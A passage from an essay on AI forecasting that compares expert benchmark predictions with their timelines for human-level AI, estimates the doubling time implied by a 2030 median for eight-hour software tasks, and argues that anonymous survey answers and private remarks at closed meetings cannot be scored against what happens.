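The AI Digest survey tested the link between benchmarks and timelines most directly. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those with shorter timelines forecast higher scores. Those with longer timelines were, if anything, slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, so a year of benchmark results didn't show whose timeline was better. People can also expect the same scores next year but differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

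The misses are a good reason to move the experts' dates for software abilities earlier, but a weaker reason to move the date for every task, and they don't show by how much. The LEAP experts' median date of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks could soon provide a better test. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of more than two years, compared with seven months on the old trend. The two medians come from separate questions, so few experts may have held both forecasts. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, the experts will have been wrong to expect such a sharp slowdown, and their AGI forecasts probably rest partly on the same expectation.

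### Forecasts without a name

Most of the survey forecasts above came from people whose names aren't public. Levermore could still score them as a group, because the organisers had recorded the question, the date and every answer, but he couldn't tell which researchers forecast well. Most respondents also couldn't be followed from one survey to the next, since only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016.

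A remark from a closed meeting usually can't be scored even in that way. The people who "seemed to buy" the scenario presented at The Curve, and those who privately doubted it, will have left no record to check against what happens in 2027.

Relying on memory instead of a published record makes this worse. Suppose twenty guests at a meeting each name a different year between 2027 and 2046, and human-level AI arrives in one of those years. The guest who named that year, perhaps by luck, has good reason to say so afterwards, while the other nineteen can keep quiet. Todd published his 7% under his own name, so he can't hide it, and readers can take it into account the next time he gives a forecast.
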